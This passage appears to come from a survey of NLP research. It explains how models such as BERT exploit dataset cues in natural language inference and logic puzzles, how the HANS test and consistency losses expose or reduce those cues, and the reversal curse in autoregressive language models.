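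Román Jaimes tested this more cleanly by keeping the hypothesis fixed and having a large language model edit the premise until the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", for example, the edited premise put two boys on a trampoline indoors. A model that ignores the premise gives both versions the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong. ELECTRA-Small got both right in 63.5% of cases. With its 89.4% accuracy, it would have done so in about 80% of cases if its errors were independent and the edited pairs were no harder than ordinary ones. The network therefore uses the premise, but less reliably when the hypothesis contains a strong cue. Further training on a mix of edited and ordinary pairs raised the 63.5% to 81.0% and left accuracy on SNLI at 88.4%.

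Deleting the easy examples would not have worked as well. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a cue for the other two labels. They recommend balancing cues across labels instead. Some statistical cues are inherent in logic itself, however, as the case of BERT trained on logic puzzles will show.

### The HANS test

Word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis is a cue in these datasets that a model given only the hypothesis can't reveal. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words that also occur in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. With the three labels equally common, a model that answers "entailment" for all such pairs would be right on about 96% of them.

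*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set for checking whether models use this rule or two narrower versions of it.

| Rule: the premise entails... | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
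| Subsequence: any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent: any complete grammatical unit in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Training on MultiNLI does little to prevent a model from learning these rules. Its training set contains 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting pairs, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those 133 pairs with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

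HANS has ten sentence templates for each rule. The rule gives the right answer in five of them and the wrong answer in the other five. A program filled each template with 1,000 sets of words, for 30,000 sentence pairs in total. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis for being absurd, such as one in which a book reads a student. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions. HANS merges neutral and contradiction into a single label, "non-entailment", so random guessing would score 50%.

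The researchers tested four models trained on MultiNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, and SPINN is given the grammatical structure of each sentence. BERT is a language model that had already been trained on a very large body of text, partly by filling in hidden words. All four scored between 93% and 100% on pairs for which the rules give the right answer. The table shows their scores on the standard test and on pairs for which the rules give the wrong answer.

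| Model | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The models' errors on HANS are better evidence of a shortcut than an ordinary fall in accuracy, because they go in the direction the researchers predicted. A model guessing at random would score near 50% on both the entailment and non-entailment halves of HANS, but these models answered "entailment" almost every time. BERT got 0% on the simplest pairs, which swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". People found HANS fairly hard too, but their errors did not lean towards "entailment". Online participants averaged 75% when the answer was entailment and 77% when it was not, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

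The researchers then added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT's scores rose to nearly 100% in every category, with no loss of accuracy on MultiNLI. DA, which cannot represent word order, still got only 26% on the overlap pairs. Evidently BERT could learn the right distinctions, but MultiNLI had too few examples that required them.

To test whether BERT had simply memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training with some of them left out. Without any examples of subject-object swaps, BERT still went from 0% to 100% on them. But without the passive sentences that entail their hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors", BERT fell from 100% to 0% on those. All the passive premises that remained in the added data were labelled "non-entailment",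 and BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut, treating the passive as a sign of non-entailment. On an outside set of comparisons, such as "the cat is not nastier than the dog", the added pairs raised BERT's score on non-entailed examples from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### Same training, different rules

The BERT scores on HANS came from one training run, and a second run might have produced quite different scores. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the starting values of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples, both set by the random seed. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer, they scored between 5% and 55%, and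 on subject-object swaps between 0% and 66%.

So "BERT uses word overlap" applies only to particular trained copies of BERT, and a buyer can't use the standard test to find out which kind of copy they have. The researchers suggest that training can end in many different configurations with equally low loss. Later work fits this explanation. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that do well on the overlap pairs and those that fail lie in separate basins, which are regions of low-loss parameter settings with higher loss between them.

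### When two predictions contradict each other

HANS compares each answer with a correct label. Li and colleagues, whose rules for this task came up earlier, compared a model's answers with one another instead. They tested the symmetry of contradiction (if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A) and, for three sentences P, H and Z, four transitivity rules:

- If P entails H and H entails Z, then P entails Z.
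- If P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z.
- If P is neutral towards H and H entails Z, then P does not contradict Z.
- If P is neutral towards H and H contradicts Z, then P does not entail Z.

The global violation rate is the share of all cases that break a rule, and the conditional rate is the share that break it among only the cases where the rule's "if" part holds.

For symmetry, the "if" part holds when the model predicts a contradiction in at least one order. The test used 100,000 sets of photo captions, drawn at random from the same topics. In one run, BERT predicted a contradiction in both orders for 10,712 pairs and in only one order for 16,091. The global rate for that run is about 16% (16,091/100,000), and the conditional rate is about 60% (16,091/26,803).

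The next table shows averages over three runs of BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI together. The values for guessing follow from the definitions, assuming a model that picks each label with probability one third.

| Violation rate | BERT | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry, global | 18.1% | 44.4% |
| Symmetry, conditional | 59.6% | 80.0% |
| Transitivity, global | 4.5% | 22.2% |
| Transitivity, conditional | 14.8% | 50.0% |

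A conference poster by Li and colleagues seems to understate BERT's advantage over random guessing, because it compares BERT's 60% inconsistency rate with a 67% rate for guessing that appears to measure something different. BERT's figure appears to be the share of sentence pairs it labels a contradiction in exactly one order, among those it labels a contradiction in at least one. A guesser would score 80% on this measure, since the probabilities are 4/9 for exactly one order and 5/9 for at least one. The 67% is the chance that a guesser who has just answered "contradiction" gives a different answer when the order is reversed. BERT's rate on that measure is about 43%. On both measures, BERT does clearly better than guessing but is still badly inconsistent.

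BERT's conditional violation rate was close to 50% for the transitivity rule that P must contradict Z if P entails H and H contradicts Z. The other three transitivity rules had rates of 9% to 16%, which brought the combined rate down. An LSTM, an older type of network, was about as consistent as BERT on every measure, even though BERT models language better.

### Could the cues explain the contradictions?

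The pair about the bamboo seller shows how a cue can break symmetry. Suppose a model ignores the premise and answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a negation. In the original order, the hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", and the model correctly predicts a contradiction. After the swap, the hypothesis is the caption about the loading dock. It has no negation, so the model no longer predicts a contradiction, even though the two sentences are still incompatible.

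The same must happen to any model that looks only at the hypothesis, unless it answers "contradiction" for every sentence or for none. If such a model answered "contradiction" for 19% of sentences, as BERT did, its conditional symmetry rate on random pairs would be about 90%. BERT's rate was well below this, at 60%, which again suggests that BERT sometimes uses the premise.

A model that looks only at the hypothesis would never violate the four transitivity rules. Z is the hypothesis in both the pairs (H, Z) and (P, Z), so the model gives them the same answer, which satisfies all four rules. Cues in the hypothesis might therefore account for BERT's failures of symmetry, but they cannot by themselves account for its failures of transitivity. The overlap rule also satisfies the first transitivity rule, because if H contains all the words of Z, and P contains all the words of H, then P contains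 all the words of Z.

None of the studies described here shows that the cues cause the violations. Gururangan, Poliak and their colleagues measured the cues but not symmetry, and Li and colleagues did not vary the cues when they measured symmetry. The suspicion is not new, since Wang, Sun and Xing, whom Li and colleagues cite, proposed swapping the two sentences to test whether a model is robust to confounding signals. A direct experiment would train one model on ordinary data and another on data with balanced cues, such as Román Jaimes's edited pairs, and compare their symmetry rates.

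BERT may instead have learned some of its asymmetry from the labels, without using a shortcut, if the workers treated the premise as a complete description of the scene. Román Jaimes notes that labels based on photo captions usually follow this convention. Under it, the premise "A man sits on a bench" can contradict the hypothesis "A man sits on a bench beside a dog", because the premise mentions no dog. If the two sentences are swapped, the hypothesis is true.

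### Turning a rule into a training loss

Li and colleagues also trained BERT to satisfy the rules. An optimiser needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters, so they replaced each true-or-false statement with the probability that the model assigns to it. "A and B" becomes the product a·b, and "if A then B" becomes min(1, b/a), which equals 1 whenever B is at least as probable as A. The loss is the negative logarithm of the resulting value, which is 0 when the rule is fully satisfied and positive otherwise.

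Applied to an ordinary labelled example, this recipe gives −log y, where y is the probability of the correct label. That is the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers already use. Applied to symmetry, it gives

loss = |log c(P, H) − log c(H, P)|

where c is the predicted probability of contradiction. If the model gives 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, the loss is log 3, or about 1.1. The first transitivity rule gives

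loss = max(0, log e(P, H) + log e(H, Z) − log e(P, Z))

where e is the probability of entailment. The training procedure adds these terms to the ordinary loss, with weights that set their importance. The new terms need no labels, so Li and colleagues could apply them to swapped copies of the training pairs and to 100,000 unlabelled sets of captions.

With these losses, Li and colleagues cut BERT's symmetry violations from 18.1% to 1.1% of all pairs, and the conditional rate from 59.6% to 25.5%. Transitivity violations fell from 4.5% to 0.6% overall and from 14.8% to 4.2% conditionally. Accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI stayed within a percentage point of its earlier level. So a model can become much more consistent with little change in accuracy on the standard tests.

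Part of the gain, however, came from the model making fewer predictions to which the rules apply. The symmetry loss is also zero when the model considers a contradiction equally improbable in both orders, and in one run the number of predicted contradictions fell from 18,679 to 4,685 while neutral answers rose from about 60% to 84%. The effect is clearest for the rule about entailment followed by contradiction. Its violations fell from 1.8% to 0.2% of all triples, but only from 49.6% to 46.5% of the triples to which it applied. The overall rate fell mainly because the model stopped making most of the pairs of predictions that trigger the rule. This may well have been right, since two random captions usually neither entail nor contradict each other, but it can't be checked without labels. Li and colleagues warn that with no labelled examples at all, the logical losses could push every answer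 to neutral, which would be consistent but useless.

### Large language models

Recent studies of these cues don't settle whether large language models have the same faults on this task. Román Jaimes used GPT-5 mini to edit the premises, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the results, but he tested a different network, ELECTRA-Small. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) also uses an ELECTRA network for its hypothesis-only baseline.

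The results for BERT may not apply to a chat model that answers from a prompt without further training on SNLI, because its training did less to reward the workers' recipes. But SNLI has been public since 2015, and a large model's training text may have included its examples and their labels, so a high score would be hard to interpret. The premise-blind test and the swap would be more informative, and both are easy to run on a chat model because they need only its answers. Researchers have already run a related check on current chat models, rewording a question and comparing the answers, and a later section covers the results.

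## BERT trained on logic puzzles

The cues in SNLI came from the habits of the people who wrote its sentences, so different writers or instructions might have avoided them. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied logic puzzles that a program, rather than people, generates at random. The words have no meaning, and every answer follows from the text of the puzzle. BERT scored almost perfectly on new puzzles from the same program but much worse on similar puzzles from a second program. The researchers traced part of this failure to a cue that comes from logic itself.

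### The puzzles

Each puzzle has some facts, some if-then rules and a query. The facts are adjectives that apply to a person called Alice. The rules have one to three conditions, as in "If frail and long and fancy, then disgusted". The query asks whether one more adjective applies. The label is True if the facts and rules prove the query, and False otherwise. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150 and has at most four times as many rules as adjectives. Zhang and colleagues call this class of puzzles SimpleLogic.

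Forward chaining solves any such puzzle. It applies every rule whose conditions are all known, adds the conclusions to the known facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. One of the paper's sample puzzles has ten adjectives, 36 rules and a single fact, that Alice is frail. The query is whether she is disgusted.

| Round | Rules that add something | Adjectives known afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If frail, then helpless. If frail, then broad-minded. | frail, helpless, broad-minded |
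| 2 | If helpless, then impatient. | the same and impatient |
| 3 | If impatient, then long. | the same and long |
| 4 | None | no change |

"Disgusted" is never derived, so the label is False. Three of the 36 rules have "disgusted" as their conclusion, but each requires "fancy", "blushing" or "frantic", and none of these is derived either.

The depth of a provable query is the number of steps in its shortest proof. If the query had been "long", the answer would have been True, at depth 3. For an unprovable query, depth is how far a solver must follow the failing proof attempts before it can rule them all out. The puzzles have depths from 0 to 6.

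### A solver with parameters set by hand

Zhang and colleagues worked out parameters for BERT by hand and proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every puzzle that takes at most n − 2 steps, which means ten steps for the standard 12-layer version. If a trained BERT fails on these puzzles, the reason can't be a lack of suitable parameters.

In their construction, the first layer turns each rule into a list of numbers divided into four slots, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a numerical signature that identifies an adjective and one more number that indicates whether the adjective is known to be true. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, fillers that are always true take the remaining condition slots. A fact becomes a rule whose conditions are all fillers, and the query Q becomes the rule "if Q, then Q", whose conclusion slot eventually holds the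 answer.

Each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. It first uses attention, the mechanism that lets a network of BERT's type (a transformer) pass information between different places in a text. Every condition slot finds the conclusion slots with the same signature and copies their truth value. The copied value lies between 0.8 and 1 if some rule has already established the condition, and between 0 and 0.2 otherwise. The layer then adds up the three values to get a sum s, and sets the truth value of the rule's conclusion to

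10 · [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)]

If all three conditions hold, s is at least 2.4 and the formula gives exactly 1. If any condition fails, s is at most 2.2 and the formula gives 0. The researchers programmed this version of BERT, and it solved every puzzle of depth 10 or less.

So BERT has enough capacity for the task. The proof doesn't show whether training on examples would find these parameters or equally good ones.

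### Rules first or labels first

The researchers wrote two samplers to draw random puzzles for training BERT. Drawing uniformly from all possible puzzles would not have worked, because over 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules.

The rules-first sampler (Rule-Priority, or RP, in the paper) picks the number of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random, and then finds the label by forward chaining. The labels-first sampler (Label-Priority, or LP) first assigns each adjective a value of true or false at random. It then adds only rules consistent with these values, which excludes any rule with true conditions and a false conclusion. Either sampler could in principle produce any puzzle in the class, and the correct answer to a puzzle does not depend on which one produced it.

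Zhang and colleagues drew 80,000 puzzles per depth from each sampler, held some out for testing, and trained one BERT on each sampler's puzzles. (The 2023 conference version of *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* gives 40,000 per depth, which agrees with the description in *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) of 840,000 puzzles in three equal parts.) The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each depth.

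| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

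At depth 6, the model trained on rules-first puzzles scored 95.5% on rules-first puzzles and 57.3% on labels-first ones, where guessing would score 50%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. This is hard to dispute for the model trained on labels-first puzzles, which fell to 66.9% on rules-first puzzles that need only one step. It is less clear for the rules-first model, which scored at least 96% on labels-first puzzles up to depth 3 and averaged 88% on them over all depths. That model may have learned something close to forward chaining for short proofs and relied on statistical cues for long ones.

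Training on both kinds of puzzle did not solve the problem. BERT again scored almost perfectly on new puzzles from the mixture, including 95.6% at depth 6. The researchers then changed the labels-first sampler slightly, so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs. The same model scored 80.3% at depth 3 and 55.2% at depth 6 on these puzzles.

The paper calls it a paradox that BERT could represent the right solution, trained on samplers that cover every possible puzzle, and scored almost perfectly, yet still failed. The samplers cover every puzzle only in the sense that each one has some chance of appearing. In the talk *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*, Van den Broeck (2023), one of the paper's authors, puts the number of possible puzzles at about 10³⁶⁰, so half a million examples are a negligible share. Puzzles that are typical of one sampler can be extremely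 rare in the other. Errors on those rare puzzles add almost nothing to the training loss, just as cows on sand added little to the loss of the background rule.

### More rules, more proofs

The cue that the researchers examined most closely follows from a property called the monotonicity of entailment. If a set of statements H entails a statement P, then every larger set that contains H entails P as well:

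H ⊨ P and H ⊂ H′ → H′ ⊨ P

Adding a rule to a puzzle can therefore make an unprovable query provable, but never the reverse. For example, adding "If long, then fancy" to the puzzle about Alice lets the chain reach "fancy", and the existing rule "If frail and long and fancy, then disgusted" then proves the query.

Random puzzles with many rules tend to have provable queries. In the rules-first data, the query was provable in 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and in 92.7% of puzzles with 80 rules. A network can thus often guess the answer by counting rules. The correlation between rule count and provability is spurious because the count does not determine the answer. For example, a puzzle might have 120 rules, none of which concludes the query.

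Zhang and colleagues found that the number of rules in a puzzle predicted its label in the rules-first data, the labels-first data and uniformly drawn puzzles. They expect the same in any dataset that nobody has deliberately built to prevent it. Unlike the negation cue in SNLI, which Gururangan and colleagues attributed to how workers wrote contradictions, this correlation does not come from workers' writing habits. The strength of the correlation differs between samplers, so a model that relies on it in one dataset makes errors in another.

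Monotonicity does not guarantee such a link, however. It describes what happens when a single puzzle is enlarged, whereas the statistic is computed across different puzzles, which a sampler can make differ in other ways too. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) measured the correlation between the number of facts and provability in their own versions of the two datasets. It was +0.12 with rules first but −0.17 with labels first, even though adding a fact can never make a provable query unprovable either. A cue can therefore be inherent in a task, in the sense that it turns up however one samples, while the sign of its correlation depends on the sampler.

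There are many other such cues. A rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one, so the average length of the rules also helps predict the label. Cues can be combined, and Zhang and colleagues argue that some would be too complicated for a person to write down.

### Balancing out the rule count

To test whether BERT used the rule count, the researchers built a version of the rules-first data in which the count did not help. For each number of rules up to 80, they discarded puzzles until half of those remaining had a provable query.

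Deleting the surplus would have distorted the data. Of the 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules, only about 170 had an unprovable query. Matching these with an equal number of provable ones would have left 339 puzzles, compared with 6,822 at 38 rules. To keep the dataset's original size and mix of rule counts, the researchers generated ten times as many puzzles as they needed, 5.6 million in all, and kept a tenth. Extending the balance to 110 rules would have taken more than a hundred times as many.

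The results at depth 6 were as follows.

| Trained on | Rules first | Balanced rules first | Labels first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced rules first | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

At depth 6, the ordinary model lost 7.2 points when the rule count stopped predicting the label. The balanced puzzles are probably a little harder, because the model trained on balanced data also did 2.6 points worse on them than on ordinary puzzles. The ordinary model's dependence on the rule count therefore probably explains only four to five points of its drop, although Zhang and colleagues say that nothing else can explain the drop. At depths 0 to 4, the ordinary model lost only 0.5 to 1.8 points.

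Balancing also raised the score on labels-first puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%, which fits the claim that the cue had kept BERT from learning a more general rule. The gap between home and away scores shrank from 38 points to 26, so the rule count accounts for about a third of the failure. The researchers plausibly attribute the rest to other cues, but they did not demonstrate this. The tables also give only one score for each model, and a second training run might score quite differently, as McCoy, Min and Linzen found with BERT on HANS. The 2023 version is somewhat reassuring because it reports that T5, another language model, also failed on the other sampler and did better after balancing.

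If removing one cue helps, it seems natural to remove them all. The difficulty is that several cues together predict the label much better than each does alone. Suppose that a share p of the puzzles with some combination of features have provable queries. For a balanced set of the original size, unprovable ones must make up half, but they are only 1 − p of what the sampler produces. The sampler must therefore produce at least

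k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many puzzles. Zhang and colleagues worked this out for one combination of three features in the rules-first data.

| Features held fixed | Provable queries | Times as much data (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, average rule length 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, the same rule length, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

These are minimum figures, since other combinations may be even more lopsided, and a fourth or fifth cue would raise the figures further. The researchers therefore conclude that removing all the cues is computationally infeasible.

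The calculation assumes that the rare puzzles turn up only by chance. A programmer could make them by taking a puzzle with a provable query and changing it just enough to break the proof. Román Jaimes did something similar when he had a language model edit the premises in SNLI.

### What a correct solver must satisfy

Monotonicity also gives a consistency constraint for these puzzles. If f is the model's answer and r is any extra rule or fact, then

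f(puzzle) = True → f(puzzle + r) = True

A tester could count contradictions by adding random rules to puzzles that the model has answered with True and seeing how often the answer changes to False. Zhang and colleagues did not do this. They compared BERT's answers with the correct labels, so their results show that BERT was often wrong but not how often it contradicted itself.

The monotonicity check would not have exposed the rule-count shortcut. A model that answers True whenever a puzzle has more than 40 rules always passes, because adding a rule raises the count and so never changes the answer from True to False. The check could expose a shortcut based on average rule length. A model that answers False when the rules are long on average might change from True to False after someone adds a rule with three conditions, which would violate monotonicity.

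Requiring that irrelevant rules leave the answer unchanged would catch the model that counts rules. In the puzzle about Alice, rules that conclude "elegant" don't affect whether she is disgusted, as long as "elegant" appears nowhere else. Adding five of them raises the total from 36 to 41, which changes the counting model's answer from False to True. Monotonicity, the property that creates the cue, does not detect this shortcut.

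### Training on proofs and edited puzzles

Zhang and colleagues first presented their results as evidence that learning to reason from data is difficult in general. They found no sign that adding more kinds of puzzle would work. The 2023 version is more cautious, concluding that training on datasets "might not be sufficient" for behaviour such as reasoning and planning. In his talk, Van den Broeck said that bigger transformers would not solve the problem, noting that the existing ones were already 99% accurate. When a model already does that well on its training distribution, the training loss provides little signal for learning a better rule. He recommended combining networks with reasoning algorithms, and a later section covers systems with built-in logic.

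Other researchers kept the network but changed its training data. *Reasoning in Transformers* adds proof steps to the puzzles, so a model can learn to choose the next inference instead of guessing the final label at once. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) does this for the harder problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula. It reports preliminary evidence that training on written-out steps helps a model with problems from a different distribution, as long as the number of variables stays in the same range.

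Vompa and Tammet, of Tallinn University of Technology, ran the most thorough test of the pessimistic view. They asked whether a transformer can learn to solve these puzzles by what they call implicit reasoning, without writing anything before it answers. They trained small networks on rules-first puzzles of depth 6 or less and tested them on labels-first puzzles, the same transfer that BERT had failed.

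Vompa and Tammet first corrected a flaw in how the original data treated depth. Zhang and colleagues had measured the depth of an unprovable query by working backwards from the query. When depth was measured forwards from the facts, most of the unprovable puzzles were shallow, so depth was a clue to the answer. Vompa and Tammet therefore balanced the data by forward depth as well.

They then created the missing counterexamples with a procedure called r2, which makes a near copy of each puzzle with the opposite label. To make a query unprovable, r2 removes rules or facts until the proof breaks, and usually adds similar-looking ones that do not restore it. To make a query provable, it adds one rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion. In the rules-first data, this reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the label from 0.28 to 0.02. The correlation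 for a stronger cue, the number of rules whose conclusion is the query, fell from 0.49 to 0.13. The method only doubles the data, so it avoids most of the burden that Zhang and colleagues calculated, but it does not remove every cue.

Their other main change was to train each network on two tasks at once: answering immediately and writing out a forward-chaining proof. The network has no access to the written proof when it answers immediately, but both tasks use the same parameters, so training on the proofs can still improve the immediate answers. The table gives the accuracy of the immediate answers for four eight-layer networks.

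| Training on rules-first puzzles | Rules first | Labels first |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.2% | 56.8% |
| Labels and edited puzzles | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Labels and written proofs | 98.4% | 81.0% |
| Labels, edited puzzles and written proofs | 98.4% | 85.7% |

Written proofs helped most. When the network also trained on proofs, the edited puzzles raised accuracy on labels-first puzzles by 7 points on average. They still raised accuracy by 8.2 points over three runs when the total amount of data was held constant, so the gain did not come only from r2 doubling the data, though the margin of 6.4 points is wide.

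Without proofs in training, the edited puzzles made no difference to accuracy on labels-first puzzles and lowered it by 27.5 points on the rules-first puzzles themselves, averaged over four pairs of networks. Vompa and Tammet suggest that these networks had been relying on the cues to reduce their loss and had nothing to learn from without them. If so, Zhang and colleagues were right about what such networks learn from labels, and weakening the cues alone did not change it.

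### Depth of the network and depth of the proof

Even with both changes, the eight-layer network got about 62% of labels-first puzzles right at depth 6, below the 68.1% BERT reached after balancing, though the two studies measure depth differently. Adding layers helped more, raising average accuracy on labels-first puzzles up to depth 6 from 85.7% with 8 layers to 96.6% with 16, 99.3% with 24 and 99.9% with 48. On puzzles from the altered labels-first sampler, networks with 24 or more layers scored 100.0%.

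A transformer trained on one sampler can therefore succeed on another, even though the edited data still contained some cues. But Vompa and Tammet changed more than the network's size from the original experiment. All their deeper networks trained on written proofs and received tags marking each word as part of a fact, a condition or a conclusion. Among the eight-layer networks that trained without proofs, none exceeded 65.6% on labels-first puzzles. It is still unknown whether a deep network could learn a general solution from labels alone, the task Zhang and colleagues set for BERT.

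In the hand-built construction, eight layers are enough for six steps, but a trained network needed 48 before its immediate answers to labels-first puzzles came within one point of its written-out ones at every depth. Vompa and Tammet cannot fully explain why it needed so many. Their measurements suggest that networks may mix two methods, forward chaining and merging rules. Merging combines, for example, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" into "if A, then C". It takes fewer layers when every rule has a single condition, but quickly becomes unmanageable when rules have several.

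Reusing the same parameters in every layer also helped. The hand-built solver does this in all layers except the first, because each round of forward chaining is the same operation. When Vompa and Tammet applied one trained layer eight times, accuracy on labels-first puzzles was 95.9%, compared with 89.1% for eight separate layers. But on rules-first puzzles of depth 6, the network often settled on its answer before the sixth pass, which suggests it was still using shortcuts on familiar data. On labels-first puzzles, the network took at least as many passes as the proof has steps.

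Proofs longer than those in training remain harder. On labels-first puzzles of depth 7 to 12, the 128-layer network scored 93.2% when it answered immediately and 98.3% when it wrote out the steps. When the puzzles also had up to 60 adjectives, twice the maximum in training, these scores fell to 78.0% and 83.0%. More adjectives alone would not lower the accuracy of a network that had fully learned forward chaining, as long as it had enough layers or could write enough steps.

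Vompa and Tammet also gave the puzzles to open models with about 30 billion parameters, without training them for the task. When these models had to answer immediately, they were no better than chance on labels-first puzzles from depth 2 onwards. Qwen 3 got more than 90% right on both kinds of puzzle when allowed to write out its steps, so it could apply the rules but had difficulty carrying out several steps without writing them down. The largest current models may do better at answering immediately.

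## Language models that learn a fact in one direction only

In the logic puzzles, each question contained every fact BERT needed. A language model usually has to rely on facts from its training data, and sometimes it can retrieve such a fact in only one direction. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in several models that learn by predicting the next word.

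### Invented people and real parents

The researchers used facts about fictional people to be sure that a model had read a fact in only one order. GPT-4 invented the names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3, an older model, on sentences about these people. The name always came first for 30 people, and the description always came first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group of 30 people had their facts presented in both orders, so that GPT-3 could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

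The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 gave exactly the right answer to prompts with new wordings.

| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model might still have learned a little about the reverse direction without getting any answers right, so the researchers compared the probability it gave the correct name with the probability it gave a random name. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs across four sizes of GPT-3. A dataset about ten times as large didn't help, nor did other training settings or a different family of models.

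As a control, the researchers showed GPT-3 three worked examples, then put the statement in the prompt and asked the model to reverse it. All four model sizes scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one. GPT-3 could therefore reverse a fact in its prompt, and the failure affects only facts stored in the parameters.

For the test on real people, the researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered 79% of these questions correctly, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. The researchers then gave it each parent's name and asked for a child, with ten attempts per pair to allow for siblings. GPT-4 named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs. It had named the parent correctly in every pair, so the conditional violation rate is about 67%.

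Selecting pairs this way favours the first question, and OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. Meta's Llama-1 models had no such training and were not used to choose the pairs, yet they too were much better at naming the parent. Berglund and colleagues call this result tentative because they did not know how often the models' training text mentioned the parent first. The experiment with invented people is the stronger evidence.

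### The rule that breaks

If A stands in a relation R to B, then B stands in the inverse relation, written R⁻¹, to A:

R(A, B) → R⁻¹(B, A)

For example, if R is "is the mother of", then R⁻¹ is "is the child of". Some relations, such as "is married to", are their own inverse. For these, the rule is the symmetry constraint that BERT broke when it judged contradictions.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that the common shorthand "if A is B, then B is A" is not always valid. It works when "is" means identity, as in "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space". It fails for "Alice is a doctor", because a doctor may be someone other than Alice, and for "Alice is Bob's mother", because reversing the sentence also changes the relation. The swap was valid in the experiment with invented descriptions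 because each description was meant to fit only one person.

A model that names the wrong director of "A Journey Through Time" contradicts its other answer, but one that answers "I don't know" has only failed to draw a conclusion. The celebrity test allowed "I don't know" and counted it as a failure, so GPT-4 contradicted itself on at most 67% of the reverse questions.

### Why training strengthens only one path

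GPT-3 and GPT-4 are autoregressive models, which predict each word from the words before it. Jeon and colleagues analyse what this does to the simplest possible text, the word A followed by the word B. In their one-layer model, s(A→B) is the score that A, as input, gives to B as the next word. The model turns the scores into a probability:

p(B | A) = exp s(A→B) / Σ exp s(A→C), summed over every word C in the vocabulary

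The training loss for this text is −log p(B | A), which contains only scores with A as the input. Each training step therefore raises s(A→B), lowers the scores that A gives to other words, and leaves s(B→A) unchanged. If all scores start at 0 and the vocabulary has V words, p(B | A) approaches 1 while p(A | B) stays at 1/V, the same as the probability of any other word given B. Berglund and colleagues had found this pattern in GPT-3.

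In a real transformer, different words share parameters, so the proof doesn't apply directly. Berglund and colleagues suggest that something similar happens anyway. Training on "A is B" may add information about B to the network's representation of A, but the loss does not reward adding information about A to the representation of B. They also cite Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training examples influence the output of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples with A and B in the same order as the test had far more influence than examples with the order reversed.

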